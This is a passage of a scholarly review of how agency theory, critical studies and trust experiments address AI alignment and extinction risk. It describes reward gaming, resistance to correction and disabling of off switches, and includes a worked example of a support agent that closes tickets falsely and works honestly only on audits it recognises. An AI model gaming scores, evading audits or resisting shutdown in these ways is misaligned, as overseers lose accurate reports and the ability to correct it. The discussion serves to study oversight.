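Nobody can write a contract that specifies the agent's pay for every action in every situation, because people cannot foresee everything, drafting takes time, and courts cannot verify some of the facts that matter. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that an AI system's reward function, the rule that scores its behaviour, is incomplete for similar reasons. They call misspecified rewards "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

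Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room. When it starts work, a vase stands in its path, and the robot ignores it because its reward depends only on boxes. A person whose contract mentioned only boxes would still walk around the vase. She would expect to pay for the damage, lose her job or feel ashamed, so courts and customs fill the gaps in her contract, but nothing does the same for the robot. A fixed rule against breaking vases would not help much, because nobody would care about a vase if the boxes held equipment for trauma patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to alignment will need systems that can draw on these outside norms.

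They also address the objection that an AI system, unlike a human agent with her own interests, gets its goal from its designer, so the system and designer should have the same goal. They reply that a designer's stated goal can differ from the intended one, and that a system trained on the stated goal may achieve it at the designer's expense.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call a system "weakly strategic" if that is all it does, as in the boat race. A "strongly strategic" system might rewrite its reward function, alter its hardware or manipulate people to prevent a correction. For this case they draw on research on renegotiation. A contractor with a favourable contract will want something in return for giving it up, and developers may similarly have to offer a powerful system something to give up its original reward function. They call these ideas speculative and note that earlier researchers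 were not optimistic about building powerful systems that would neither resist such changes nor manipulate people.

This early version of the analogy therefore included resistance to correction, the step that turns misalignment into loss of control. It also defined the principal very broadly. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield measured misalignment against the welfare of all the "relevant humans", including people who neither designed nor used the system but were affected by it.

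### From the developer's problem to the adopter's

Kaltenpoth and Müller, who work in a business department at Paderborn University, presented their paper at a German information systems conference in September 2024. They take the idea of alignment as an agency problem from Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, but in their version the principal is the organisation that adopts a language model, and the agent is the model. In practice, the organisation's data scientist does the principal's work.

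Kaltenpoth and Müller use "failure" to mean output that is off-topic, discriminatory or harmful. They cite lawyers who faced sanctions after a chatbot invented court cases, and a delivery company whose chatbot swore at a customer. Customers usually blame the company for such failures, so it has good reason to prevent them. They adopt a definition of an aligned model as one that is helpful, honest and harmless. This is broader than a definition based only on pursuing the intended goal, because a model can get a fact wrong without pursuing any other goal.

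Their scheme, LLM ATLAS (Agency Theory-Led Alignment Strategy), follows an organisation through the phases of adopting a model. For each phase, they identify what the organisation cannot see, then look for remedies in published reviews of alignment research.

| Phase | What the organisation cannot see | Remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the business problem | Nothing specific to alignment | None |
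| Acquiring data | Errors and bias in very large datasets | Documentation of the data; examples that people have written or checked; analysis of the dataset |
| Selecting a model | How the developer trained it, and on what | The developer's documentation; benchmark scores; prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour |
| Training and evaluation | What the model learns | Human feedback; good examples; careful prompts; answers tied to source documents; further tests |
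| Deployment and monitoring | Whether the model behaves as intended in use | A second model as supervisor; fact-checking; detection of toxic language |

This is a useful checklist for a bank that wants a chatbot, because it shows when a buyer can use each technique. Kaltenpoth and Müller present it as a first proof of concept. They built it from existing literature reviews and did not test whether organisations that follow it have fewer failures.

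The scheme is weakest against a system that behaves differently when someone is testing it. In the economist Michael Spence's model of the job market, a degree reveals ability only because it is harder for weak candidates to earn than for strong ones. A benchmark score likewise reveals alignment only if scoring well is harder for a misaligned model than for an aligned one. This condition probably holds for a model that invents court cases, but it fails for one that recognises the benchmark and behaves well until the test is over.

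Some of the hidden information is held by the laboratory that trained the model, rather than by the model itself. The laboratory writes the model's documentation and may have aims that the buyer does not share. *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (Stocker and Lehr, 2025) uses the term "shadow principals" for the developers, platforms and advertisers whose objectives a user's AI agent may also serve. A shopping assistant that steers customers towards its maker's products may be doing what the maker intended, in which case the customer has an agency problem even though the maker still controls the assistant.

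Kaltenpoth and Müller's comparison between training and pay is less convincing. They describe reinforcement learning from human feedback as the same strategy as a bonus for excellent project management. But a bonus offers people something they already want, while training changes the model and may change what it pursues. Agency theory explains much more about how people with given wants respond to pay than about how those wants form, which is where goal misgeneralisation occurs, as it did in the agent that kept collecting keys.

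ATLAS counts as a reframing of the loss-of-control argument under the four-question test. It keeps unintended behaviour as the cause and the model's opacity as part of the mechanism, but it limits the harm to embarrassment or legal trouble for one company, and its remedy is a set of checks by the buyer. Kaltenpoth and Müller cite neither of the 2023 statements. They drew on technical papers about alignment, so their work is evidence that alignment research can reach IS scholars independently of public warnings.

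Other theorists give the principal's role to someone else. In *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025), the principal is an individual user, who implicitly proposes a contract with each prompt, while *Reinterpreting agency theory in the era of artificial intelligence* treats alignment as something the user perceives. In *Task delegation from AI to humans*, Urbach, Walter and Hofmann reverse the roles and study AI systems that assign tasks to people. They start from evidence that people and AI perform better together when the AI does the delegating. If so, companies have a commercial reason to hand decisions to AI, which is how the passive form of loss of control would begin.

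The analogy has also reached one of the main management journals. The Journal of Management Studies' special issue *Artificial Intelligence* includes "When AI Becomes an Agent of the Firm", by Beth Humberd and Scott Latham. The title makes the firm the principal and gives AI the role that agency theory usually gives executives. In the theory's usual form, failure would then mean that the AI acted against the firm's interests, and the remedies would be oversight and incentives. No title in the issue mentions catastrophe or loss of control of AI. In the issue's introduction, *The Acceleration of Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers, Hunt and colleagues (2026) complain that researchers often treat AI as one thing, although systems that predict, generate text or act on their own work differently. The complaint applies to agency theory too, because a system that only forecasts sales has few opportunities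 for hidden action.

### Matching control with accountability

*Taming Artificial Intelligence*, an article by Grote, Parker and Crowston for the *Academy of Management Review*, is the most direct response to the 2023 debate in this literature. Its opening paragraph cites the pause letter and quotes a journalist's description of AI as a leviathan that might end up "taking over and killing us all". The article describes the letter as a call for a moratorium on further development but leaves out its threshold, so readers could think the moratorium applied to every firm that builds or adapts AI.

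Agency theory supplies only part of their argument, and the agents in it are people. Developers, users and senior managers may all pursue their own interests. Accountability gives them a reason not to, because it obliges them to explain their conduct to a principal who can judge it and impose consequences. The principal may be an employer, a regulator, a court or society at large. The agents are supposed to control the AI system, which means being able to understand, predict and influence it.

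Grote and colleagues use "alignment" to mean a match between people's control over outcomes and their accountability for them. Alignment fails when people have one without the other. For example, a doctor who relies on a diagnostic system she does not understand is still accountable to her patient but lacks enough control. Grote and colleagues expect such mismatches to cause harms including biased hiring, wrong diagnoses, stress at work and financial losses.

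Who should answer for a system depends on how far it adapts on its own:

- If the system is simple enough to explain and leaves the final decision to its users, the users answer for the outcomes and the developers for how it functions.
- If the system is large and complex but its developers have frozen it, so that it no longer learns, the developers answer for the outcomes too. They can set limits on where people use it.
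- If the system keeps learning from new data, even its developers have only partial control. They should test and monitor it closely and confine it to an "operating envelope", for example by restricting face recognition to well-lit photographs. If they cannot establish even partial control over how it functions, senior management must answer for it.

The people involved should negotiate these matters throughout the system's life. Grote and colleagues expect better results when companies share information, try to see the problem from each other's position and treat accountability as a common norm. In their example, researchers and a public health agency designed a contact-tracing tool for Covid-19. After long consultation, the team chose a model that everyone could understand over a slightly more accurate but far more complex one.

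Grote and colleagues take the possibility of losing control more seriously than Kaltenpoth and Müller do. They think we may be approaching a point where "no human has full system control anymore". But they attribute this to complexity and continuous learning, and do not consider that a system might have learned the wrong goal. A frozen language model belongs in their middle category, where the developers control how the system functions as long as they can choose the techniques. Safety researchers also worry about frozen models, because freezing a model that has learned the wrong goal preserves that goal.

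Making senior management the last resort seems to conflict with the principle that people should answer only for what they can control. An executive is unlikely to understand a neural network that its own builders don't understand. The principle can still hold if executives answer instead for the decision whether to build such a system at all. Grote and colleagues hint at this when they discuss managers who push a system to its limits for competitive advantage, and mention a safety researcher who left OpenAI days after it launched a new model.

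Grote and colleagues also write that organisations may choose a system's capabilities to fit the control they want people to have. Developers can freeze a system or go back to rules that programmers write by hand. This is surprisingly close to the pause letter, since a firm that followed the advice would not build what it could not control. However, Grote and colleagues rely mainly on negotiation. They acknowledge a role for regulators but do not propose a government moratorium, which was the letter's fallback.

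Their six propositions are hypotheses for others to test. One of them, that powerful companies will give up some control once accountability becomes a shared norm, looks doubtful. They also report that Tesla frustrated a federal safety agency's attempts to learn how its Autopilot system works, and that Uber refuses to disclose the algorithms that match drivers with customers. A laboratory that believes it is in a race has even more to lose from disclosing how its systems work.

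### A support agent that closes tickets

An example helps show how much of the loss-of-control argument fits inside agency theory. Suppose an AI system answers a company's customer support tickets and scores one point for each ticket it closes. If it works honestly, it solves and closes 70 out of 100 tickets. If it games the score by closing tickets without solving them, it solves only 50 but closes 95, so 45 closures are false.

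The score has risen from 70 to 95, but customers have 20 fewer solutions. A manager who looks only at closures will conclude that the system has improved.

The company now audits tickets at random, each with probability *p*, and deducts five points for every false closure it catches. It will catch 45*p* of them on average, so the expected score from gaming is

95 − (5 × 45*p*) = 95 − 225*p*.

Honest work still earns 70 points. Gaming earns less than that on average when 225*p* is greater than 25, that is, when the audit rate *p* exceeds one ninth, or about 11%. Gaming would earn an average of 72.5 points at an audit rate of 10% and 68 at 12%.

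The company can halve the number of audits it needs by doubling the deduction to ten points or by halving the reward for closures to half a point. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw a similar lesson from economists who studied agents with several tasks, some easier to measure than others. A school that pays teachers by test scores may get more test preparation and less creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can work better.

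All of this depends on the system not knowing which tickets the company will check. Suppose it can tell. It then works honestly on those tickets and games the others, which earns

70*p* + 95(1 − *p*) = 95 − 25*p*,

with no deductions. This is more than 70 unless the company audits every single ticket. At an audit rate of 20%, well above the original threshold, the system would score 90. The auditors would check 20 tickets and find no false closures, while 36 of the other 80 tickets would be false. The company would have a clean audit report and a worse service than it had with honest work.

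Even partial recognition of audits raises the audit rate the company needs. If the system recognises a share *r* of the audited tickets and games the rest, the expected score becomes 95 − 25*pr* − 225*p*(1 − *r*), and the company must audit at a rate above 1/(9 − 8*r*). That is 20% if the system recognises half the audits and about 56% if it recognises nine in ten. Oversight therefore costs more as the system's situational awareness grows.

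### A principal who can monitor, sanction and dismiss

The ticket example reproduces the early steps of the loss-of-control argument quite well. The company rewards a proxy, the system exploits it, and a more capable system can hide that it is doing so. But the company can also monitor, penalise and get rid of the agent, as agency theory normally assumes a principal can.

Monitoring requires a principal who checks. MIT IDE's *Adding AI to the Org Chart* describes an experiment in which managers and executives had 20 minutes to review as many of five documents as they could. The researchers told some that an AI tool had produced the documents, and others that the author was an AI team member named Alex-3. Across the 813 usable responses, the groups barely differed. But among managers whose organisations already had "AI employees", those who reviewed Alex-3's work monitored it 16% less than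 those who reviewed the tool's. This subgroup result needs confirmation, but such a drop could matter. If a company audits 12% of tickets and that rate falls by 16%, it audits only about 10%, and the agent would again benefit from gaming.

Even diligent managers may not be able to follow what they are checking. Kolt (2026), in the law review article *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that monitoring, incentives and enforcement will work on AI agents that make decisions nobody can interpret and operate at unprecedented speed and scale. Using AI to supervise AI does not remove this difficulty. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) lists what one AI system may be unable to see when it delegates work to another, including the second system's reasoning and the text it is working from. It also mentions self-preservation as a goal that can emerge in language models,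 so at least some technical work on agency problems still allows for a real conflict between a system and the people it serves.

Sanctions raise a more philosophical problem. In *Rethinking Agency Theory*, Vaezi (2026) objects that agency theory presupposes free will and a capacity for responsibility, and that IS researchers overlook this when they apply the theory to AI. The objection is persuasive about blame, since it makes no sense to hold a chatbot responsible as one would an employee. It is weaker against the ticket example, where the arithmetic requires only that the system's behaviour responds to its score.

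That requirement is still demanding. A deduction changes the system's behaviour only if the system already plans around its score, or if someone uses the score to train it further. Many companies rent a model that they cannot retrain. Where training is possible, the penalty could teach the system to stop closing unsolved tickets, or only to stop closing those that look like audits. The system would get the same score either way on every ticket the company checks. Penalties also come after the harm. This is acceptable for a false closure, but penalties are useless against a catastrophe that leaves nobody able to impose them.

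The power to dismiss an AI system most clearly separates the adopter's problem from the developer's. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow a distinction from the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, the capacity to make a decision take effect. An off switch gives people formal authority over an AI system. They have real authority only if they know when to use the switch and the system has not disabled it, and a strongly strategic system would have reasons to withhold the information they need. A company that rents a chatbot can usually ignore this distinction because it can cancel the contract and leave the shutdown to the developer, who has no one else to leave it to.

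## Critical and philosophical studies of the extinction argument

Scholars who used agency theory borrowed parts of the safety argument but mostly did not discuss extinction. A few others asked whether the extinction argument is sound. The fullest critique from the IS field is *Talking existential risk into being*, by Westerstrand, Westerstrand and Koskinen (2024). Two of the three work in information systems science at the University of Turku in Finland.

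Westerstrand and colleagues critique what they call the existential threat argument, the claim that AI surpassing human intelligence is possible, perhaps inevitable, and could cause human extinction if nobody controls it. They treat this argument as a discourse because they think the way people talk about a technology affects how others fund, build and regulate it. This approach is familiar in information systems research, and they cite decades-old work by Swanson and Ramiller on how public talk about a new technology helps it spread.

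### Truth, truthfulness and rightness

They judge the argument by a theory of the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. He separates communicative action, in which people try to reach a shared understanding by giving reasons, from strategic action, in which they try to get their way by other means, such as bargaining, authority or a hidden agenda. Anyone who sincerely wants to be understood makes three claims at once, and a listener can reject the statement if any of them fails:

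- **Truth:** what the speaker assumes about the world is correct.
- **Truthfulness:** the speaker means it.
- **Rightness:** the statement fits norms that apply to the situation.

For example, a manager who says an office must close because the building is unsafe is claiming that the building is unsafe, that safety is the real reason for the closure, and that managers have the right to make this decision.

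Westerstrand and colleagues cite both 2023 statements and draw examples from the conduct of technology executives, a speech by a British minister and British policy documents. They did not collect a systematic sample of texts.

They draw on the philosophy of mind to argue that the extinction argument is false. They think belief in superhuman AI depends on reductionism, the view that the mind is a product of matter, so that engineers could build one by arranging matter correctly. They reply that nobody can explain a whole just by describing its parts. A physicist who tracked every atom involved in the 2008 financial crisis would still not have explained it. Human intelligence, in their view, comes from having a body and sharing a life with other people, whereas a language model calculates which words are likely to occur together.

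Westerstrand and colleagues may have a good objection to claims about conscious machines, but they treat consciousness and intelligence as almost the same thing. The loss-of-control argument needs only a system that is good at achieving goals. They reject this behavioural idea of intelligence because it encourages people to see human qualities in devices as simple as thermostats. But a thermostat with a faulty sensor can overheat a room without understanding heat. Their own example of the financial crisis also weakens their case, because the crisis had no body or mind and still did enormous damage that nobody intended.

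To assess truthfulness, they look at who gains from the warning. Sam Altman spoke of extinction while running a company whose mission was to build the technology, and Elon Musk signed the pause letter while apparently investing in a company with the same aim. OpenAI called for regulation in public and lobbied to weaken parts of the EU's AI Act. Oliver Dowden, then Britain's deputy prime minister, quoted the extinction statement to the United Nations in September 2023 as an "expert consensus", although many experts disagree with it. His government wanted Britain to become an "AI superpower", had disbanded its independent advisory board on AI ethics, and had chosen a technology investor to lead its task force on frontier AI.

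These are reasons for suspicion, but Westerstrand and colleagues admit that they cannot know anyone's motives and that some people sincerely believe the warning. Their examples are mostly of people with something to sell or a strategy to promote. Geoffrey Hinton fits this pattern less easily, because he left Google so that he could speak openly about the risks of AI. Even people who benefit from giving the warning may be right about the danger.

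As for rightness, they find that the argument relies on the values of Western liberalism, which emphasizes individual freedom, and longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh most heavily in today's decisions. They ask why the rest of the world should accept these values when OpenAI relied on low-paid workers in Kenya to label its data and the profits go elsewhere. They also cite research suggesting that longtermism may require people to act on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits.

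This is a fair challenge to a government that neglects present harms for the sake of people who may live in a million years. But people can object to extinction without accepting longtermism, because extinction would kill everyone now alive, including the workers in Kenya.

Westerstrand and colleagues conclude that the argument fails all three tests, at least in part. They think any existential risk comes from people, who might, for instance, put AI in charge of nuclear weapons. They also think politics and law remain "firmly in control of technology", but they give no evidence for this claim, which safety researchers dispute. The claim is also hard to reconcile with their own complaint that AI companies are shaping policy to suit themselves. They reject the argument without examining the mechanism that safety researchers describe.

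### The dark side of IT

*Does the Dark Side of IT Present an Existential Risk to Humanity?* (Butler, 2024) brought the subject to the Americas Conference on Information Systems in August 2024. IS scholars use "dark side" for the harm done by technologies that are also useful. *AMCIS 2024 CFP* (Moqbel, 2024), a call for papers for the same conference, gave the examples of smartphones, social media and work emails, which keep people connected but also interrupt them. None of these has a goal of its own. Butler's question is therefore still about existential risk, but the suspected cause is information technology in general rather than a misaligned AI system.

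Butler calls his method postphenomenological. Phenomenology is the philosophical study of experience as people live it. Postphenomenology applies this approach to technology, and Rosenberger (2024) calls it a kind of toolkit for exploring how people design and use things. Its founder, Don Ihde, studied the relations people have with their devices. Someone who wears glasses looks through them and soon forgets they are there. Someone who reads a thermometer interprets a number instead of feeling the cold. Someone who talks to a chatbot may respond to it almost as to another person.

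Researchers in this school do not think a technology has a fixed nature, good or bad. They ask what a device leads people to notice and what it leads them to stop noticing. A study of navigation apps might find that drivers reach unfamiliar places more easily but no longer learn the way. The method works well for studying harms that build up through everyday use, but it is less suited to a system that hides its goal, because such a system could be pleasant to use.

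Neither paper appeared in one of the field's eleven premier journals. Westerstrand and colleagues published in *AI and Ethics*, and Butler presented in the AMCIS philosophy track, which invited purely philosophical submissions in its 2026 call. This does not show that the premier journals refused such work. Scholars choose where to submit, and *AI and Ethics* accepted the Turku paper just over three months after receiving it, which is very fast by the standards of business journals. The two papers show that some IS scholars were willing to discuss extinction, but the best-developed response in a premier journal remains the editors' argument from hype.

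### Hidden assumptions in 81 papers

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), from universities in Switzerland and Germany, reviewed the academic literature on existential risk more systematically. In September 2024 they searched two large research databases, Scopus and Web of Science, for terms such as "human extinction" and "rogue AI". They found 233 publications and kept 81 after removing duplicates and papers that did not focus on the subject. At least two of the three researchers read each of the 81.

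Some critical studies have examined what writers on AI extinction take for granted. Many of these writers describe AI as a rival to humans and treat its results in games and tests as evidence of general ability. Many also connect the loss of control with consciousness, sentience or autonomy. They often move from today's AI to artificial general intelligence without defining the term or explaining how one would lead to the other.

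Numerical forecasts are also common in the sample. One author gives a 5% probability that artificial general intelligence will arrive within a few years. Another paper speculates that AI agents built on language models could reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe to about 0.05%. Bareis and colleagues object that nobody can verify such figures, yet they look objective and give authority to the people who produce them.

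The most important gap reported in this literature is that almost none of the papers consider what AI development depends on, including chips, data centres, investment, politics and the companies that own the infrastructure. One exception is a paper by David Thorstad, who argues that growth in AI capabilities will reach physical limits as transistors shrink. Another author compares uncontrolled AI to a market economy that already manipulates people in pursuit of a return on capital.

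Bareis and colleagues turn their findings into a checklist for readers, which includes these questions:

- Does the author define AI by consciousness or similar qualities?
- Does the author assume that more computing power will inevitably produce superhuman abilities?
- Does the author present a catastrophe as an event whose probability people can calculate?
- Does the scenario take account of economic, material and political conditions?
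- Does the author or the author's employer benefit from attention to AI?

A board member could apply this checklist to a consultant's optimistic forecast as easily as to a warning. The review's findings are harder to use, because Bareis and colleagues mostly report them in words such as "many" and "considerable" instead of counts. Their search terms also did not include alignment or rewards, so an experiment in which an AI agent learned the wrong goal would have reached their sample only if the researchers had also written about catastrophe. They included only peer-reviewed work, which left out the preprints in which much alignment research first appears. The lack of technical evidence in the 81 papers may therefore reflect how the search was done as much as it reflects the argument itself.

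These critics go further than their evidence when they call these futures "wishful worries" instead of plausible developments. Even if most papers on a subject are poorly argued, the best one may still be right. Conceptual criticism can show that a conclusion does not follow, that a key term has two meanings, or that a public debate leaves out the people most affected. It cannot show how large a risk is, which requires evidence about what AI systems can do, how they behave and whether safeguards work. The same limit applies to philosophers who defend the warning.

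### Replies to three popular objections

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) sets out three objections from the media as premises and conclusions, then looks for weak steps in each. Risto Uuk, one of the paper's seven authors, works for the Future of Life Institute. His affiliation is a reason to check the replies to the objections carefully, though readers can judge the logic for themselves.

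Some critics argue that extinction talk is a distraction that draws attention and money away from harms AI already causes. Jecker (2024) makes a version of this argument in a medical ethics journal. Swoboda and colleagues break it down into four supposed effects of extinction talk: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for systems that do not exist yet.

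Swoboda and colleagues doubt that extinction talk drives AI investment, gives executives power over policy, or draws attention away from other AI harms. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022 to 2023, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Executives have long been powerful in policy debates, and in the tobacco and energy industries they played risks down. In 2024, California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models. Swoboda and colleagues also cite an analysis which found that interest in AI ethics, and funding for it, had held up or grown.

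The examples show that governments can deal with present harms while people warn about extinction, but they don't show how much more governments would have done without the warnings. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs are real, since work such as removing biased material from training data might do little to prevent a catastrophe. The objection that extinction warnings distract from present harms is a claim about cause and effect, so experiments are a better way to test it than logic.

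One objection to the extinction argument is that AI is dangerous only when people are careless, greedy, ignorant or malicious. On this view, society already has good reasons to correct these failings, so it has little need to spend heavily on studying an AI takeover. Westerstrand and colleagues come close to this position when they locate the existential risk in people.

Swoboda and colleagues reply that researchers may have to study takeover scenarios to learn which human failings matter most. They also imagine many scientists who each work responsibly but whose discoveries become dangerous in combination. A defender could call the lack of coordination a human failure too, but if every harm from technology counts as human weakness, the claim is true by definition and gives no guidance about what to do. It is also unclear whether people can overcome their weaknesses in time. Leading experts,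 for example, disagree so sharply about AI risk that at least some of them must be badly wrong.

This is the most convincing of the three replies. A company that trains a model on a poor proxy has made a human mistake, but someone still has to find out what the model learned.

Some critics argue that people will have many chances to stop a dangerous AI. The psychologist Steven Pinker advised anyone worried about a doomsday computer not to build one. Others point out that even a superintelligent system would depend on people for electricity and chips until the whole economy was automated, and that people could deny it weapons and switch it off.

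In reply, Swoboda and colleagues expect such a system, once it exists, to earn money on financial markets, manipulate people, break into military networks and store copies of itself in many places. They think people would have a better chance before it exists, but developers may not recognise a dangerous system and competitors may not agree to stop. No leading laboratory joined the pause that the 2023 letter requested.

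Swoboda and colleagues' reply is strong on the period before a superintelligence exists. Pinker's advice and the pause letter are more similar than they seem, because both depend on laboratories choosing not to build something. The reply is weaker on the period after a superintelligence exists. A system that makes a fortune on the stock market still needs people to run power stations and chip factories. It might pay them or deceive them into doing so, but Swoboda and colleagues do not explain how it could manage without them. They also define a superintelligence as better than humans at almost everything, including persuasion and planning, which nearly guarantees that it will win in their scenarios.

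The paper says academics have published very little criticism of the existential risk argument, and it does not discuss Westerstrand and colleagues or Jecker. It therefore does not answer the objection that the idea of superhuman AI is philosophically confused. The objections it covers either accept that such a system could exist or set the question aside.

### Sudden and gradual catastrophe

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, questions the assumption, often shared by both sides, that present harms and extinction are separate subjects. In the usual scenario, which she calls decisive, an extremely capable AI system causes an abrupt event that kills everyone or permanently ruins civilisation. She proposes an accumulative alternative, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society over time until a shock it could once have survived causes a collapse from which it cannot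 recover.

| | Decisive | Accumulative |
|---|---|---|
| Source | One superintelligent system with a harmful goal | Many AI systems, none of which could cause a catastrophe alone |
| Spread | Rapidly, through nearly every part of society | Through particular sectors, whose problems then reinforce each other |
| Course | One accelerating sequence of events | A slow loss of resilience, then a trigger |
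| Kasirzadeh's remedy | Central control, similar to nuclear non-proliferation | Many bodies that monitor different sectors and share data |

Her main illustration is a thought experiment set in 2040. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made it hard to know what is true, criminals break into homes through connected appliances, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out among people who no longer trust official information, governments cannot coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

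Kasirzadeh uses systems analysis to trace how a disturbance in one part of a network affects the others. Some effects feed back and grow. In her scenario, more surveillance provokes more resistance, which governments answer with more surveillance. Other effects stay small until they cross a threshold and the whole system changes abruptly.

The accumulative hypothesis needs evidence that AI-related damage outpaces repair, as well as evidence of the damage itself. In an example with invented numbers, society's resilience starts at 100 points, AI-related disruptions remove eight points a year, and repairs restore five. Resilience falls by three points a year and reaches 49 after 17 years. A shock of 50 points, which society could have absorbed at the start, would then overwhelm it. If repairs restored eight points a year, resilience would stay at 100 and society could still absorb the shock.

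Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She answers that the modern world is far more connected, citing Covid-19, which quickly grew from a regional outbreak into a global emergency. The pandemic supports only half of her case, because it showed how fast a shock can spread, but economies and supply chains then largely recovered. She also addresses the objection that nobody could track so many interacting problems. She considers the complexity realistic and proposes monitoring for early warning signs, but leaves it to later research to identify the dangerous thresholds.

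The accumulative version suits IS research well because the field has long studied people and technology together, on the principle that a system's effects depend on the organisation that uses it. An IS scholar could follow several hospitals as they adopt the same diagnostic software, record which skills their doctors lose, and find out whether the hospitals could still function if the software failed. Such studies could estimate how quickly damage and repair happen in one sector. They would also fill the gap that Bareis and colleagues found, because they start from institutions, money and infrastructure, and they would be relevant to Butler's question about the dark side of IT.

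The main difficulty is scale. IS researchers usually study problems within a company, a platform or an industry, such as a hospital coping badly with a software failure, and these are far smaller than the end of civilisation. To connect the two, they would need to work with economists, engineers and political scientists.

The accumulative version also does not require a misaligned system. Kaltenpoth and Müller kept unintended behaviour as the cause but reduced the scale to one company. Kasirzadeh keeps the original scale, but much of the surveillance and propaganda in her scenario does what its users want, so solving alignment would not prevent it. She recommends studying both paths. IS scholars have good reason to take the gradual one seriously, but if they studied only that one, they would learn little about the risk that a laboratory's new model behaves well until nobody can switch it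 off.

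## Experiments on perceived alignment and on whether extinction talk distracts

IS researchers also run experiments on how people respond to AI, and one series explicitly addresses alignment. In *Relationship Between Trust in the Artificial Intelligence Creator and Trust in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Saffarizadeh, Keil and Maruping (2024) studied how people's trust in a company carries over to the AI system it makes. The paper appeared in the issue of the *Journal of Management Information Systems* that Zwass introduced with his warning about existential threats. It is the only article under "AI alignment" in the journal's keyword index, though the index may not yet cover recent issues.

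### Trust in an assistant and in its maker

Psychologists call this carry-over "trust transference". A customer who trusts a company is more likely to trust a salesperson it sends, even at a first meeting. Saffarizadeh and colleagues ran four randomised experiments to test how the carry-over depends on three attributes that they relate to alignment. Creator-based steerability is the creator's ability to steer the system, and user-based steerability is the user's. Autonomy is the system's ability to act independently of both.

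Trust in the creator carried over more strongly when the creator could steer the system than when the user could steer it or when it was autonomous.

Saffarizadeh ran an earlier experiment of this kind for *Conversational AI Agents* (2020), a doctoral dissertation that Keil supervised. The experiment measured distrust instead of trust and varied three characteristics that closely resemble the later ones.

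| Characteristic in 2020 | What participants read about the assistant | Closest attribute in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Inheritability | Its design allows, or does not allow, the company to embed its own values | Creator-based steerability |
| Trainability | Users can, or cannot, retrain it to behave as they like | User-based steerability |
| Free will | It can, or cannot, make autonomous choices based on objectives it sets itself | Autonomy |

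Saffarizadeh recruited 600 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and kept the 489 who passed attention checks. They first read about an invented company, NextGen, and about half read that it had harmed its customers. They then read a description of NextGen's assistant, Amanda, with one sentence on each of the three characteristics, while a synthetic voice read the text aloud in the style of a newscaster. Finally, they rated eight statements on a seven-point scale, including "Amanda would exploit users' vulnerability given the chance". The average rating was the measure of distrust.

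The company's bad reputation raised distrust of Amanda by 1.4 points on average. The effect varied a good deal with the rest of the description:

- It was about 1.5 points when Amanda had none of the three characteristics.
- It was 2.7 points when the company could embed its own values.
- It was only 0.5 points when users could retrain Amanda.
- It was 1.0 point when Amanda had free will.

The evidence on free will is the weakest of these. The reduction from 1.5 to 1.0 was statistically significant at the usual threshold only because Saffarizadeh used a one-sided test. Free will also made people warier of Amanda in its own right, by about 0.7 points on average.

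Distrust affected what people would let Amanda do. Its effect was more than twice as large for tasks Saffarizadeh classed as critical, such as monitoring the user's health, as for minor errands, such as buying groceries.

### When alignment is something a user perceives

Saffarizadeh defined all three characteristics by what people perceive. Inheritability, for example, is how far users think an assistant gets its values from its creator. This makes sense in a study of distrust, because distrust depends on what people believe. But Amanda did not exist, so it had no goals that could differ from anyone's intentions, and no participant's rating could be right or wrong.

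People can trust a real system even when it is misaligned. For example, human raters approved of the simulated claw that only seemed to grasp a ball. Training an assistant to earn high trust ratings could lead to the same problem. People can also suspect a system that may be working as intended. *Moral (Mis-)alignment in AI* (2026), a paper from a European IS conference, gives the example of LinkedIn users who complained that the site's ranking system had unfairly reduced the reach of their posts. The paper accepts that such complaints are not definitive evidence of bias, but they still make the system a subject of dispute.

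A trust questionnaire therefore cannot detect the failure that the 2023 warnings described. If users give an average rating of six out of seven both to an assistant that pursues the intended goal and to one that does so only while someone is checking, the ratings cannot distinguish the two. Participants in the 2020 experiment sensibly became more suspicious of an assistant with objectives of its own, but only because they had read about those objectives in a description, which users of a system that hides its goal would not have.

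In their 2024 study, Saffarizadeh and colleagues set out to explain trust and do not claim to measure safety. Trust matters because it influences whether people use a system and what they entrust to it. They also ask whose goals and values a system should follow, a question any account of alignment has to answer. They recommend that developers stop applying one alignment strategy to all users, because people's values differ. Safety researchers would want limits on this, since a user who can retrain an assistant completely could also remove its safeguards.

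In the earlier results, NextGen's ability to embed values in Amanda made almost no difference to distrust (0.08 points) when NextGen had a good reputation, but added 1.3 points when it had a bad one. Embedding values is different from being able to correct or stop a system. If the same pattern holds for that ability, a well-regarded laboratory could keep firm control of its models without putting users off, but users of a distrusted laboratory's models might resent such control, even though safety requires it.

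The 2024 study counts as reframing the argument under the four-question test. The central issue is still whose goals a system follows, but the harm is now misplaced or missing trust, and the remedy is to tailor alignment to the user.

Other research offers concepts for connecting trust to how a system behaves. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI* (2025) separates a system's actual trustworthiness from its perceived trustworthiness, and treats reliance as reasonable only when the two match. Irlenbusch's review of economic experiments, *Human Trust in AI* (2026), likewise ties the value of AI to whether people rely on it appropriately. An experiment on alignment could follow the same logic by giving participants two working assistants, one trained to pursue a hidden goal, and testing whether they trusted that one less.

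### Misalignment that employees can see

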